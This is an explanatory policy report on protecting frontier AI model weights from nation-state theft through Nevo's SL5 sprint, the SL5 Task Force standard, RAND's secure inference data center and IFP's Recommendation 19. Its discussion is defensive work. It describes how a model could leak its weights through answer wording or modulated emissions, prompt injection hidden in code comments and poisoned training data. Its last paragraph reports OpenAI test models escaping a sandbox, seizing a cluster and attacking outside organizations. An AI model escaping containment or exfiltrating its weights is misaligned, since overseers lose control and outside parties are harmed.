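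The hardware tasks may be harder to agree on. The government has kept some of its anti-tamper technology from companies because it is sensitive. Nevo suggests licensing or releasing relevant technology, but commercial use would give foreign intelligence services more chances to obtain and study the devices. Officials would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of protecting AI data centers. He also suggests a stockpile of critical AI components, modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, so that the country could add secure capacity quickly. Unlike oil, chips become obsolete, so the government would have to keep replacing them. The supply-chain map would include shipping routes and handling, since someone can tamper with a component after it leaves a trustworthy factory.

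The access rules would cover both weights and algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and know-how for building models. Nevo wants every way of accessing the weights, including those that employees use, to prevent anyone from copying or changing them alone. Some of the screening might require exceptions to employment law, and he cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

### From a feasibility study to full-scale sites

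Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation. He proposes building one in three stages.

CAISI and the Departments of Defense and Energy would begin with a feasibility study. They would check whether government or commercial buildings could be converted and specify what a new one would need. Harris and Harris had heard from several teams that conversion probably wouldn't work, so the agencies might quickly turn to new construction. They would also determine what legal powers the government needs and who would operate the site.

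The Defense or Energy Department would then fund, direct or build small pilots. These would run finished models but would not pretrain new ones (the long initial training on huge amounts of data). Engineers could test individual SL5 components there, train staff and solve design problems before anyone paid for a large site. The other agencies and companies involved would have access to what they learned. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a design for such facilities, which RAND says builders can implement today with proven technology. RAND began that work on its own initiative and paid for it partly with philanthropic gifts, so some of the design work has gone ahead without a sprint.

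The pilots would also handle sensitive work for government clients. This is Nevo's best answer to doubts about untested tools, because people would depend on the equipment and notice when it failed. In an emergency, a company could also move a model to a pilot site if it discovered after training that the model was critical to national security.

Under that plan, a spy might already have copied the model from the less secure site where the company trained it. A small pilot without pretraining also would not provide a secure place to build the model's successor. The emergency site would be most useful if a company suspected before the end of training that its model might need protection and had kept the weights reasonably secure until then.

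If the pilots succeeded, the Defense or Energy Department would lead AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and specialized builders in building full-scale sites. Nevo expects this to take "tens of billions in funding." The Defense Department would help with physical security, and the intelligence agencies would help with counterintelligence. Only vetted people who were needed to run a site could enter it.

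The government would own these sites but operate them through partnerships similar to the Energy Department's national laboratories. At most of those laboratories, a university, company or other contractor runs a government-owned site. The government controls the land, guards and classified equipment, while the contractor, which has more freedom over pay and recruitment, hires the technical staff. This arrangement is useful for SL5 because government and industry each have part of the expertise.

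But a national laboratory works mainly for the government, while an AI company would bring its own valuable product and might share the building with a competitor. Nevo doesn't explain who would own or control the models inside, what companies would pay, or whose work would come first when computing capacity was limited. He implies that the full-scale sites would train models, since he restricts only the pilots, but he doesn't say so outright. These details affect how much power the program would give the government, because a company might legally own its weights but be unable to use them without access to a federal building.

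### Mock attacks and shared intelligence

Every three months, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems using the methods of a hostile state. Nevo calls these "live-fire" exercises. The testers would try to break into buildings, deceive employees and exploit zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. They would also receive an employee's login details to test how much damage a rogue insider could do. Commercial testers can do some of this work, but Nevo says they cannot replicate states' advanced techniques.

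If an attack succeeded, the company would know exactly what to repair. A failed attack would be harder to interpret, because a quarterly exercise has to be short, while a real OC5 operation can last for years. The agencies may also withhold their best techniques from the tests, since using a secret flaw risks revealing it. Passing several exercises would be good evidence that a company could stop many attacks, but not that it had reached SL5.

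Nevo wants to require companies to fix critical findings quickly. He doesn't name a law that would let officials compel a private company to do so, or explain what would happen if it refused. The CIA's part in attacks on American companies would also need clear legal limits, even if the attacks were authorized.

The other continuing service would be a threat-intelligence program. Intelligence agencies would collect and analyze information about foreign plans to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems, then send companies regular reports and urgent warnings. Key employees would get security clearances faster so they could read classified material. Companies would also have a way to share what they noticed with one another and with the government.

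In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo give examples of why companies need this help. Chinese law requires anyone with a presence in China to report newly found zero-days to the government, which Lahav and Nevo say passes them to its hackers, so China has more unknown flaws to use than any single organization could discover. States have also kept whole methods of attack secret for decades. A researcher showed publicly in 1985 that someone could read information from a computer's electromagnetic emissions, but many governments had been spying this way since the Second World War. A company can't look for a kind of attack it has never heard of, but an intelligence agency might at least tell it where to look.

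IFP has since recommended a more active program, in which the FBI, NSA and CIA would help companies monitor their applications, divide up sensitive information and mislead spies, including AI agents sent to steal research. The White House would give the agencies their orders in a classified national security memorandum. Nevo's plan has no comparable way to make the agencies act.

### What Nevo leaves undecided

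Nevo gives no itemized budget. His "tens of billions" refers to the full-scale sites, and he does not price the other tasks, including the pilots that would have to come first. Lahav and Nevo had said in their talk that there was some preliminary analysis, but that the field still needed robust work on how much it would cost to reach SL3, SL4 or SL5 and how much productivity would be lost. Without those figures, Congress could not tell how much to provide in the first year or what it would get for funding only half the plan.

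No single official would be responsible for the sprint. Two White House offices share the lead, several tasks go to one agency "or" another, and two tasks are assigned to no agency. If a pilot opened two years late, the Defense Department could blame the Energy Department, and both could blame the White House. In January 2026, IFP invited further proposals for its collection and offered to help selected authors find a project lead and philanthropic funding. That help could start a small project, but the sprint needs a leader with authority over federal departments, which only the president can grant. In November 2026, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still argued that the federal government must treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility.

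The plan also has no dated milestones. Nevo gives the order of the facility work but doesn't say when the study should end, when a pilot should open, or what the pilot must withstand before full-scale construction begins. Officials could spend the whole two to three years on studies and still claim to be following the plan.

The most serious omission is a rule for when to activate SL5. Nevo says the option could be critical "if and when" AI systems develop strategically important capabilities, but he doesn't define those capabilities or say who would decide whether a system has them. The companies' own rules were little help in 2025. By Nevo's account, Google DeepMind planned to move only to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, while OpenAI committed to no specific security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly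 more likely. Lahav and Nevo described a "huge debate" over where to set the red lines for triggering protective measures.

A workable rule would have to allow for the time activation takes. Suppose officials need three months to decide and builders need another 18 to prepare a site. The trigger must then be a warning sign that appears at least 21 months before the danger. If officials wait until a model is strategically important, its weights will spend those 21 months under weaker protection. A secure site that is already running would shorten the delay, so the rule depends partly on how much the country builds in advance.

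IFP has suggested a way to prepare such decisions for a related problem, AI systems that rapidly improve AI research. Under its proposal, CAISI would consult companies and outside experts on "if-then" commitments, under which a certain level of capability or risk in a model would trigger a protective measure or a decision about the model's release. IFP does not yet ask anyone to commit to particular rules and sees most of the value in planning before events move quickly. The sprint could use the same method for SL5, as long as the companies agreed on the trigger before any of them knew whose model would reach it first.

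## What is the SL5 Task Force building, and what does it leave to government?

Nevo's sprint depends on the White House, but a private group, the SL5 Task Force, has been working toward the same goal since March 2025. It began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Its leaders were Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist who had founded the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive. The task force's mission, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is to give American AI companies the option of SL5 in the coming years and let them "activate SL5 within 3-6 months of choosing to do so."

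The Task Force works on two tracks. On the executive track, decision-makers from AI companies, data center operators, chip providers and government look for obstacles to SL5 and ways to overcome them. On the technical track, engineers and researchers work in groups on machine, network, software, supply-chain and personnel security. The Task Force had about 40 members in May 2025, according to Thiergart. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), more than 100 people had taken part by the end of the year, including government security specialists and security engineers from frontier AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported the work.

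Besides preventing theft, the group wants to keep an AI system from escaping or seizing control of the data center it runs in. Thiergart argues that companies should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat. She doesn't think any design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but believes strong containment could allow more time to find better solutions.

MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a program that trains AI safety researchers, describes the project's later plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier AI companies, test its physical security and measure how much an isolated network slows researchers down. The page also lists Thiergart as chief executive of Security Level 5 and a former IST director, so the Task Force appears to have become independent of the institute.

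### What three to six months would require

Even SL3 takes six to 12 months under RAND's framework, so a company could reach SL5 in half that time only if it had done nearly all the slow work beforehand. It would need to have a hardened building, chips with the right security features and vetted staff by the day of the decision. It could then spend the remaining months disconnecting networks, moving weights and getting staff used to the new rules.

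This makes the option more expensive for companies than in Nevo's plan, where federal agencies would lead much of the early work. A company would have to pay for shielded walls and order special chips years before it knew whether it would need them. If it put off these purchases, it would have to add the construction time to the three to six months.

The target has also varied. *Lisa Thiergart*, a staff page from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives it as one to three months. Neither page includes a month-by-month schedule, so both figures are better understood as design goals than as estimates.

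### A standard that fills in the blanks

The Task Force finished the first version of its SL5 Standard by the end of 2025 and published it in March 2026. A paper by Thiergart and colleagues followed in May. The standard is an overlay, which adapts the NIST SP 800-53 catalog to a particular use. It covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalog's families.

Many entries in the catalog contain blanks for an organization to fill in. One requires isolating certain components that support certain functions, but doesn't specify either. In the SL5 Standard, the components are "Weight Enclaves," isolated parts of the network that hold the most sensitive models, and the functions include training, inference, fine-tuning and research into how models work internally. Additional guidance explains what isolation should mean for an AI company.

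*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports this approach. It compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models, found that none had been designed for AI training, and recommended writing overlays on proven standards such as NIST's. One gap concerns network traffic. Companies usually inspect data as it enters or leaves a building, but most traffic in AI training runs between chips inside the building, at volumes that are hard to inspect. The SL5 Standard addresses part of this problem by requiring the chips to encrypt everything they send one another.

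The first version is deliberately incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues started with facilities, hardware and workforce because companies must plan these years ahead, and they want SL5 to remain possible by 2028 or 2029. The full version will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold Secret information. The first version's smaller number of controls, 43 compared with 262 in RAND's framework for SL3, therefore doesn't mean that SL5 is simpler. Ten of the 43 mainly refer the reader to NIST's general guidance on supply chains, while those on enclaves and AI chips contain much more original work.

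In the Task Force's design, the whole SL5 network sits inside "Red Zones," windowless, soundproofed and electronically shielded areas where nobody may use a wireless device. The network has no connection to the outside, so the design as written would not let a customer send a request over the internet to a model on it. MATS describes the goal as protecting companies' "core internal operations," which would include training and research. RAND's design for an SL5 facility covers only running finished models.

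### A cap on data leaving the enclave

The most direct protection for the weights is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. An intruder, a dishonest employee or the model itself could try to send the weights out in small pieces. Even if monitoring missed the theft, the hardware would still limit how fast the weights could leave.

The limit on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the information the company needs to send out. If a one-terabyte model is compressed to a tenth of its size, the company could send out only about 3 kilobytes, or roughly 800 tokens of text, per second to keep a full copy from leaving within a year. Twenty AI agents writing 40 tokens a second each would use all of that. RAND's 2024 limit of 50 gigabytes a month is about six times as high.

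Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to use less of the allowance. A company could discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only its answer, or combine many results into one. The protected model could also write a general plan for an experiment and leave the details to a less capable model outside the enclave. These methods would help, but some researchers would lose information they now use. For example, someone trying to understand why a model gave a strange answer may need the reasoning more than the answer.

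Researchers would also lose the ability to experiment freely on the weights. The standard bans interactive coding inside enclaves, so nobody can run code and revise it in a live session. All code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it enters. This would especially frustrate people who study a model's inner workings, because they need direct access to the weights and often don't know what they are looking for until they see it. Rules are looser in the rest of the SL5 network, where AI agents can run experimental code on restricted machines without full human review.

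A device that limits bandwidth needn't take years to install, but the enclave around it might. The enclave's computers must stand in shielded racks that cut electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The racks guard against spies who read the computers' emissions and against an advanced model that deliberately varies those emissions to send a message. Builders have to plan for this shielding early. Thiergart and colleagues don't say how many months it would add or how much slower researchers would work, but the prototype's productivity tests could supply some of the missing numbers.

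### Security built into the chips

In an AI server, an ordinary processor called the host gives instructions to the accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the model's calculations. An attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from an accelerator's memory. The SL5 Standard therefore requires accelerators to block access from the host, even by someone with full administrative control of it. This is a form of confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it.

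The contract to buy the chips must require several features that work together:

- Each chip has a built-in cryptographic identity and can prove to another machine that it is running approved software.
- The chip itself controls which parts of its memory the host can reach.
- It runs only signed code, which covers the small programs that carry out individual calculations as well as the basic software that starts the chip.
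- Physical protection extends to the computing cores, because the chip has to decrypt data there in order to use it.

Signed code may still not be enough, because an attacker could run several harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip check the whole sequence, or that engineers combine many operations into larger programs and verify those. Either method would make it harder to try new ideas, since a researcher who invents a faster way to do a calculation would have to wait for someone to check and approve it.

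The lead time is long because buyers can't add these features to existing chips. The features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the chip company sends the finished design to the factory. AI companies must therefore explain what they need while designers are still deciding on a chip's basic structure. Once the chips arrive, the AI company tests a sample, for example by checking that the host cannot read protected memory.

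The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have limited influence because so few companies make key AI hardware. A chip maker could reasonably hesitate to redesign a profitable product for a security level that no customer has yet adopted. The companies on the Task Force could make a stronger case together than any one of them could alone. A government promise to buy, like the one Kraprayoon proposed, would be stronger than a joint request.

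### Vetting staff without a government clearance

A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit an employee than to break into an isolated network. The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Employees fill in a private version of the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances, and the company checks their answers against sources it can lawfully use. It also interviews people at the two highest levels and their references. The company repeats the screening every 13 months for weight custodians and every 18 months for staff at the lowest level.

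Higher levels bring tighter restrictions. Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work, and those at the fifth also face restrictions after they leave. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve any operation on the weights, so an adversary can't carry one out by recruiting a single person.

Thiergart had explained in her talk why companies couldn't simply copy the government's system. She considers US clearances too slow for the industry, and many technical employees are not US citizens and would be hard to replace. She also thinks dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity too much. Companies would also struggle to persuade their engineers to move to a remote data center. The standard partly accommodates this by letting Red Zones span several locations, so a city office could connect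 to a distant data center if the company built both to the same standard.

Two of its rules may be hard to combine. Any system that can reach SL5-protected information must be in a Red Zone, and only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Taken literally, every researcher who works on the protected network must either be a custodian or have one nearby all day. Making hundreds of researchers custodians would give an adversary hundreds of people to target, but a small group of custodians would spend much of their time as escorts.

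The company would also have to begin vetting long before it activated SL5. The standard permits provisional access while a check is under way if other safeguards make up for the risk. But a company that tried to screen its whole research staff in the final three months would have many people waiting at once or working with the weights before their checks were finished.

### Problems the authors have not solved

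Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time, or whether companies can check every sequence of operations in real training and research without making the work impractical. These questions matter more than most of the others they list, because a company that built everything else but lacked suitable chips would still have a serious weakness where the weights are in use.

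Training across several sites would also be difficult. Companies may have more than one enclave, but they can't connect them directly by network, and any transfer larger than the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Chips in an ordinary training run combine their results every few seconds, while a courier with a four-hour drive between two sites could make only six one-way trips a day. A company would have to fit the entire run into one facility or find a training method in which distant groups of chips rarely exchange data. If neither is practical, it might have to choose between meeting SL5 and building the largest model it could.

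The standard also requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area and screen it before it enters, to stop attackers from planting a backdoor in the training data or hiding instructions meant to mislead the model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best existing detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that a solution would need a research breakthrough. Human reviewers can help with suspicious items, but they could never read a full training dataset. The SL5 Standard is therefore a much more convincing plan for preventing theft than for preventing this kind of sabotage.

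Other questions are narrower but could still cause long delays. The standard doesn't set a specific bandwidth limit or specify whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room. Privacy laws in Illinois and California, where many of the industry's employees work, may restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. It is also unresolved how a company should screen foreign employees whose records it can't check in the usual way.

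### Where a private standard runs out

On several points, Thiergart and colleagues describe something a company can do by itself and then identify a government resource that might work better.

| Need | What a company can do alone | What government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Check private and public records that it may lawfully use | Shared information, classified contracts or new legal powers |
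| Encryption between sites | Use two commercial devices from different makers, one after the other | Stronger NSA-certified devices, which only agencies and their contractors can get |
| Trustworthy components | Buy from qualified suppliers and inspect the parts | Access to the Trusted Foundry program, normally limited to government contractors |
| Approval of Red Zones | Have its own security officer certify them | Accreditation by an outside authority |

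Self-certification is probably the weakest of these substitutes. A security officer whose employer has spent heavily on a building would be under pressure to approve it, and customers and rivals would have little reason to trust the result. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether private certification gives meaningful assurance. Private vetting is almost as weak. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies may need government involvement to screen people well enough to guard against an SL5 attacker, and a private sensitivity level would not let its holder read classified warnings about that attacker.

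A standard also doesn't fund the research it depends on. The Task Force can use philanthropic money and help from companies to build a prototype, but developing new accelerators or reliable ways to detect poisoned data would be a much larger project. IST says the group plans to propose research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA and to set up continuing cooperation between the government and AI companies. Neither plan commits an agency to spend money.

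The Task Force is developing methods for mock attacks at the SL5 level, and Thiergart wants the US intelligence agencies to take part. The prototype would be a sensible place to start, because the agencies could attack it without endangering a company's weights, and the engineers could change the design before anyone built a large site.

Getting companies to adopt the standard may be harder than any of this, because the participants' employers don't have to follow it. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a given security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations, much as the Institute for Progress proposed for its Special Compute Zones.

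The government could also require SL5 through its purchasing. At a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July, Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay, and her colleague Luis Cosio presented AI705, which adapts the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms to AI data centers. NIST's work in this area is also voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that NIST publications often become requirements in federal contracts. SP 800-53, the catalog on which the SL5 Standard is based, already has. An agency could therefore make SL5 a condition of buying AI services for its most sensitive work, though a company could still decline the contract.

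## Can a small facility at Security Level 5 be built now?

RAND believes a small SL5 facility can be built now if it only runs finished models. In August 2026, RAND published a design for a purpose-built SL5 site, called a secure inference data center (SIDC), and said it could be built today with proven technology. When RAND (2024) introduced its security levels, it said that some of the measures against the most capable states weren't yet feasible.

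RAND's new optimism probably comes more from a smaller task than from two years of technical progress. The 2024 benchmark covered a whole company that trains models, experiments on them and serves the public, while an SIDC does no training and suits only a few kinds of work. The benchmark also relied on a sealed device that would store the weights and answer requests, and RAND could not find one in 2024. An SIDC applies a similar idea to an entire building, so engineers don't have to fit all the protection into one device.

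The SL5 Task Force's standard keeps researchers on the protected network but cuts that network off from the outside. RAND's proposal instead excludes training and keeps a narrow channel for incoming requests and outgoing answers.

### The path of a request

A computer has to decrypt a model's weights before it can run the model. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that the computation needs full access to the weights, the request and the answer, because methods of calculating on encrypted data aren't mature enough for AI at the necessary scale and speed. While a model is running, its weights are therefore readable somewhere inside the computer, and the facility has to keep attackers away from them.

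RAND's design divides the system into strictly separated zones. Data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction, control the flow of information, and formally verified protocols govern the messages between zones. The simplified example below shows how such parts could work together, though a real SIDC might arrange them differently. Suppose an engineer at the Energy Department wants a model to look for security flaws in a program that controls part of the power grid.

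The engineer's request arrives in an outer zone, the only part of the site that outsiders can reach. A small machine there accepts plain text up to a set length and discards everything else. Attackers often hide malicious code in documents because the software that opens them is complicated and usually has flaws. This machine has no such software to exploit and no account to log in to. Attackers who take it over anyway may be able to read requests, which would be a real loss, but they won't find any weights there.

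The text then crosses a data diode into the inner zone. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a glass fiber and only a light sensor at the other, so no software change can make it send data backward. An attacker who gets malicious code through can't use that line to receive stolen data or learn whether the attack worked. This is a serious handicap, because hackers usually work by trial and error. The diode also makes engineering harder, because ordinary network software waits for confirmation that data has arrived. The diode can't carry that confirmation back, so the sender has to add extra copies or error-correcting data.

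Both zones need a protocol, a set of rules for what a message may look like and what the receiver does with it. An attacker would try to send a malformed message that makes the receiving machine malfunction. Testing can catch many of these messages, but formal verification can prove that the machine follows the rules for every possible input. Such proofs are much easier for small components. A device with ten on-off settings has 1,024 possible combinations, while one with 100 settings has more than a million trillion trillion. This is one reason RAND wants purpose-built parts with as few features as possible.

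If engineers write a rule that permits a harmful message, a machine proven to follow its rules will accept that message every time. A check on a message's format also can't evaluate what the words mean. An attacker could hide an instruction to the model in the comments of the grid software, and it would pass as ordinary text. The model might then give a misleading answer, although the attacker still couldn't connect to the model.

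In the inner zone, the model reads the program and writes its answer. The machines run fixed software, so an intruder can't exploit an update service or install new tools over a network. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also proposes a chip that can perform only the operations needed for inference and has no general-purpose commands for copying weights. RAND's design instead uses computing hardware already on the market. Ordinary AI chips can copy data, so the parts around them have to stop the copies from leaving.

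The answer goes out through another diode, so outsiders can't send commands back along the same line. This exit is the hardest part of the site to secure because useful information has to leave through it. A compromised machine, or the model itself, could encode pieces of the weights in the answer's wording. The answer might still look like a normal report on grid software and pass every format check.

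The time needed to steal the weights then depends on how much text leaves the site. A one-terabyte model compressed to a tenth of its size contains 800 billion bits. If the site produces 1,000 tokens a second and an attacker can hide one bit in each, stealing a full copy takes about 25 years. At a site that produces 100 times as much text, it would take about three months. A small facility is therefore easier to protect than a large one, even if both have the same diodes and walls.

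Checking the answers could slow the leak further. One method is to record the model's random choices, repeat the calculation on a separate machine and compare the results, which leaves less room for a hidden message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to increase the time needed for covert theft from minutes and hours to days and years. Its stated goal is to move a system from SL3 to SL4 and build a basis for SL5, so SL5 would also require other protections.

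A spy could also bypass the request path and attack the machines directly. Confidential computing helps against a dishonest operator, but Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that physical attacks on the chips it relies on are documented. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can produce signatures that look just like genuine ones. That is a good reason to let very few people near the chips, as RAND proposes.

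### What the site gives up

Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a consultant, explain some of the thinking behind these choices in their slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), which describe how they planned an AI data center to withstand a nation-state. They don't mention the SIDC by name, but their choices match it so closely that the slides probably describe part of the same work. They compare the data center to a factory, list the steps it has to perform, and remove as many steps and features as they can.

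They also conclude that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside." RAND's framework for SL3 consists mostly of such controls. An SIDC would need a new building with much less to control. Each restriction hinders the people who use the site as well as attackers.

| Restriction | What an attacker loses | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Constantly changing code and researchers with direct access to the weights | New models and further training of the one they have |
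| Fixed software | A way in through updates | Quick repairs and new features |
| Limited connectivity | A live connection for giving commands and taking out data | Web searches, outside tools and fast conversation |
| Restricted physical access and minimal staff | Chances to plant equipment or recruit a technician | Quick maintenance and upgrades |
| Delayed and intermittent service | Pressure on staff to bypass a safeguard whenever the site goes down | An answer whenever they need one |

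Comer and Young list the last restriction, and the others also appear in RAND's design. Excluding training may be the most important restriction, since the Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for training.

Fixed software could be the hardest restriction to keep. AI companies release new models several times a year, and a new model may need different code to run it. An SIDC that never changed its software might be stuck with an old model long before its chips wore out. If its operators replaced the model every six months, they would have to bring in new weights and code ten times in five years, and each delivery would give an attacker a chance to smuggle in something malicious. The operators could reduce the risk by checking every delivery at a separate site, but they would still have to open the building more often to keep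 the model current.

RAND recommends SIDCs for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. They would suit work that is highly sensitive and can wait, such as analyzing a large set of intelligence reports or examining classified software for flaws. They would not suit a public chatbot, a coding assistant that needs the internet, or an AI agent that operates other computers. Scientists also couldn't use an SIDC to retrain a model on new data.

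A small facility is less clearly suited to emergency response. A team with a week to plan for the spread of a new virus could use a site that is only available intermittently, but a grid operator with five minutes to prevent a blackout could not rely on it. Agencies would need a less secure backup for urgent work and would have to decide beforehand which questions could be sent to it.

### How much confidence the design deserves

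The Institute for Progress quotes RAND as assessing "with high confidence" that an SIDC built to RAND's strategy can protect weights, algorithms and inference data for five years of operation. RAND adds that the SIDC can use off-the-shelf computing hardware and that "No fundamental research breakthroughs are required." This five-year period is the site's working life, not the five years of development that RAND mentioned in 2024.

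RAND's claim covers confidentiality and integrity, meaning that nobody steals or alters what is inside. It doesn't cover whether the site keeps running. If an attacker cut off the electricity for a month, the claim would still hold, but anyone who depended on the model would lose access to it. Harris and Harris warned that a country in an AI race might be tempted to move its weights somewhere less secure if it lost a secure site, so an SIDC might need a second one as a backup.

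The claim also assumes that the builders follow the strategy. A contractor who installs the wrong cable, or a supplier who delivers a chip with a hidden flaw, could defeat a sound design. Even with that condition, the claim is stronger than RAND's hedged definition of SL5. The experts who told RAND in 2024 that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker would need to be persuaded that the SIDC is an exception, though they might accept this because it does so little.

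RAND bases its confidence on analysis. Its peer-reviewed report describes a "concept-to-circuit" method, in which engineers start with the purpose of the whole site and work out its security requirements down to the individual circuits. Comer and Young used a related method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers developed to prevent accidents in complex systems. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid, such as theft of the weights. They then examine each part of the system that controls something to find when its actions could lead to one of those losses.

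For example, the controller at the exit of an SIDC can release an answer or hold it back. Releasing it would be dangerous if the text contained hidden pieces of the weights or went to the wrong person, and holding it back could be dangerous if somebody urgently needed it. The analysts turn each case into a requirement, such as that the controller may release text only after a separate machine has checked it. Then they ask what could make that machine fail, and continue until they reach parts simple enough to verify.

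Comer and Young contrast this method with the common practice of listing threats and adding a control for each. A list of known threats is a weak basis for stopping a state that has kept some of its methods secret for decades. Removing the internet connection also prevents internet attacks that the designers have never heard of. The argument is persuasive for features the site can do without, but less so for those it must keep, such as the chips, the power supply and the exit, because analysts still have to imagine how an attacker might use them. Comer and Young also found that the method needs specialists if it is to give accurate results.

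No finished SIDC is yet known to have withstood expert attackers from an intelligence agency. RAND recommends that others begin detailed design and prototyping, so "can be built today" means that the necessary technology exists, but a builder would still have many choices to make. A prototype could show that the parts interfere with one another, that repairs require far more visits than planned, or that agencies won't tolerate the delays.

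*AI Security Priorities* describes tamper resistance against top state attackers as an active area of research and reports leading firms' estimates that development would take 18 months to four years. The current federal standard for tamper-resistant devices, FIPS 140-3, does not explicitly account for attacks by nation-states. A suitable standard would have to add features such as sensors that detect an intrusion and circuits that immediately erase the secrets inside.

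RAND and those estimates could both be right. A tamper-resistant enclosure may have to survive in an enemy's laboratory, but the machines in an SIDC stay in a building that almost nobody may enter, so limits on access could make up for weaknesses in the enclosure. However, if a detailed design needed enclosures that could withstand a bribed technician alone with the machines for an hour, the builders might have to wait for the research. Counting from the agenda's publication in July 2026, the estimates would put those enclosures between January 2028 and July 2030.

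### Recommendation 19

The most direct proposal for building such a site comes from *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 IFP report by Fist, Khan and colleagues about AI systems that automate AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." IFP was unsure whether slowing down would be wise, so it looked for steps worth taking either way. Each recommendation is meant to have a low cost or a clear benefit even if automated AI research and its risks turn out to be unlikely.

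In Recommendation 19, IFP estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead of China in AI capabilities and argues that stealing model weights could quickly erase this lead. It expects foreign states to prioritize such theft if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, because they could use the stolen model to develop their own.

The recommendation has four parts:

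- CAISI and the NSA would write guidelines for industry on protecting weights at SL4 or SL5, with help from the Defense Department, other intelligence agencies and federally funded research centers such as RAND.
- The agencies and research centers would build a prototype cluster at SL4 or SL5 for sensitive government work.
- AI companies, chip makers or large cloud companies could supply the hardware for a pilot in kind, as equipment instead of money.
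- If the situation demanded it, a company could transfer highly sensitive weights to the government's more secure site.

IFP calls for "consensus" guidelines, and RAND and the SL5 Task Force have already done much of the drafting. The agencies would still have to reconcile two different designs, one that excludes training and one that excludes outside users. It would be sensible to write separate guidelines for each kind of site, so that the agencies could build an inference site before settling the harder questions about training.

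Accepting hardware from industry would make the pilot easier to fund. According to IFP, RAND estimates the cost at $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for an enterprise-scale site. A chip maker could cover part of the smaller sum by donating its own products, without waiting for Congress. But a foreign intelligence service might tamper with chips it knew were going to a secret government site, so the company should draw them at random from ordinary stock and let the government inspect them. Donors might also expect priority in using the site, so officials should settle whether they will get it before accepting anything.

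IFP wants this cluster to be separate from the one it proposes for verification, meaning ways to show outsiders what a data center is doing with its chips. Some verification equipment could give attackers and dishonest insiders more ways in. The site's security staff would also want to show very little to a foreign inspector, who would want to see as much as possible. IFP still wants the secure cluster to allow as much verification as it safely can.

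### A first step toward the sprint

Nevo also wanted small pilots before full-scale sites, but as part of a 15-task program, whereas Recommendation 19 starts with only guidelines and one small building. IFP cites the sprint for the later stage, when the government would scale up the design.

The pilot's operators would learn things that another study can't show, including how many requests the facility could handle in a day, how long users waited, how often someone had to go inside for repairs, and what skilled attackers managed to steal. Other agencies could copy the design if the results were good, and the government would lose a relatively small sum if they were poor.

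Even a successful pilot would leave much of the sprint untested, because running an inference site would teach little about how to secure training. IFP also eventually wants secure facilities large enough to help find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their Glasswing and Daybreak programs. Facilities of that size would release more text, creating more chances to smuggle out the weights, so they would need tighter checks on each answer than a small pilot does.

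The program might also stop after the pilot. A working SL5 site would look like progress, while companies went on training their best models in ordinary data centers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that the facilities now being built are not on track to be secure against advanced nation-states. IFP's Recommendation 19 names several agencies but puts none in charge, and it sets no result that would oblige the government to continue. Congress could at least decide in advance what the pilot must achieve and when it will consider paying for the next stage.

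The prototype might also help stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside server. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organizations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The models were still running on OpenAI's servers, so the company could shut them down. IFP worries that a future model could copy its weights to a private cloud server, where no single organization could reliably stop it. A model inside an SL5 site would have no direct way to reach such a server.

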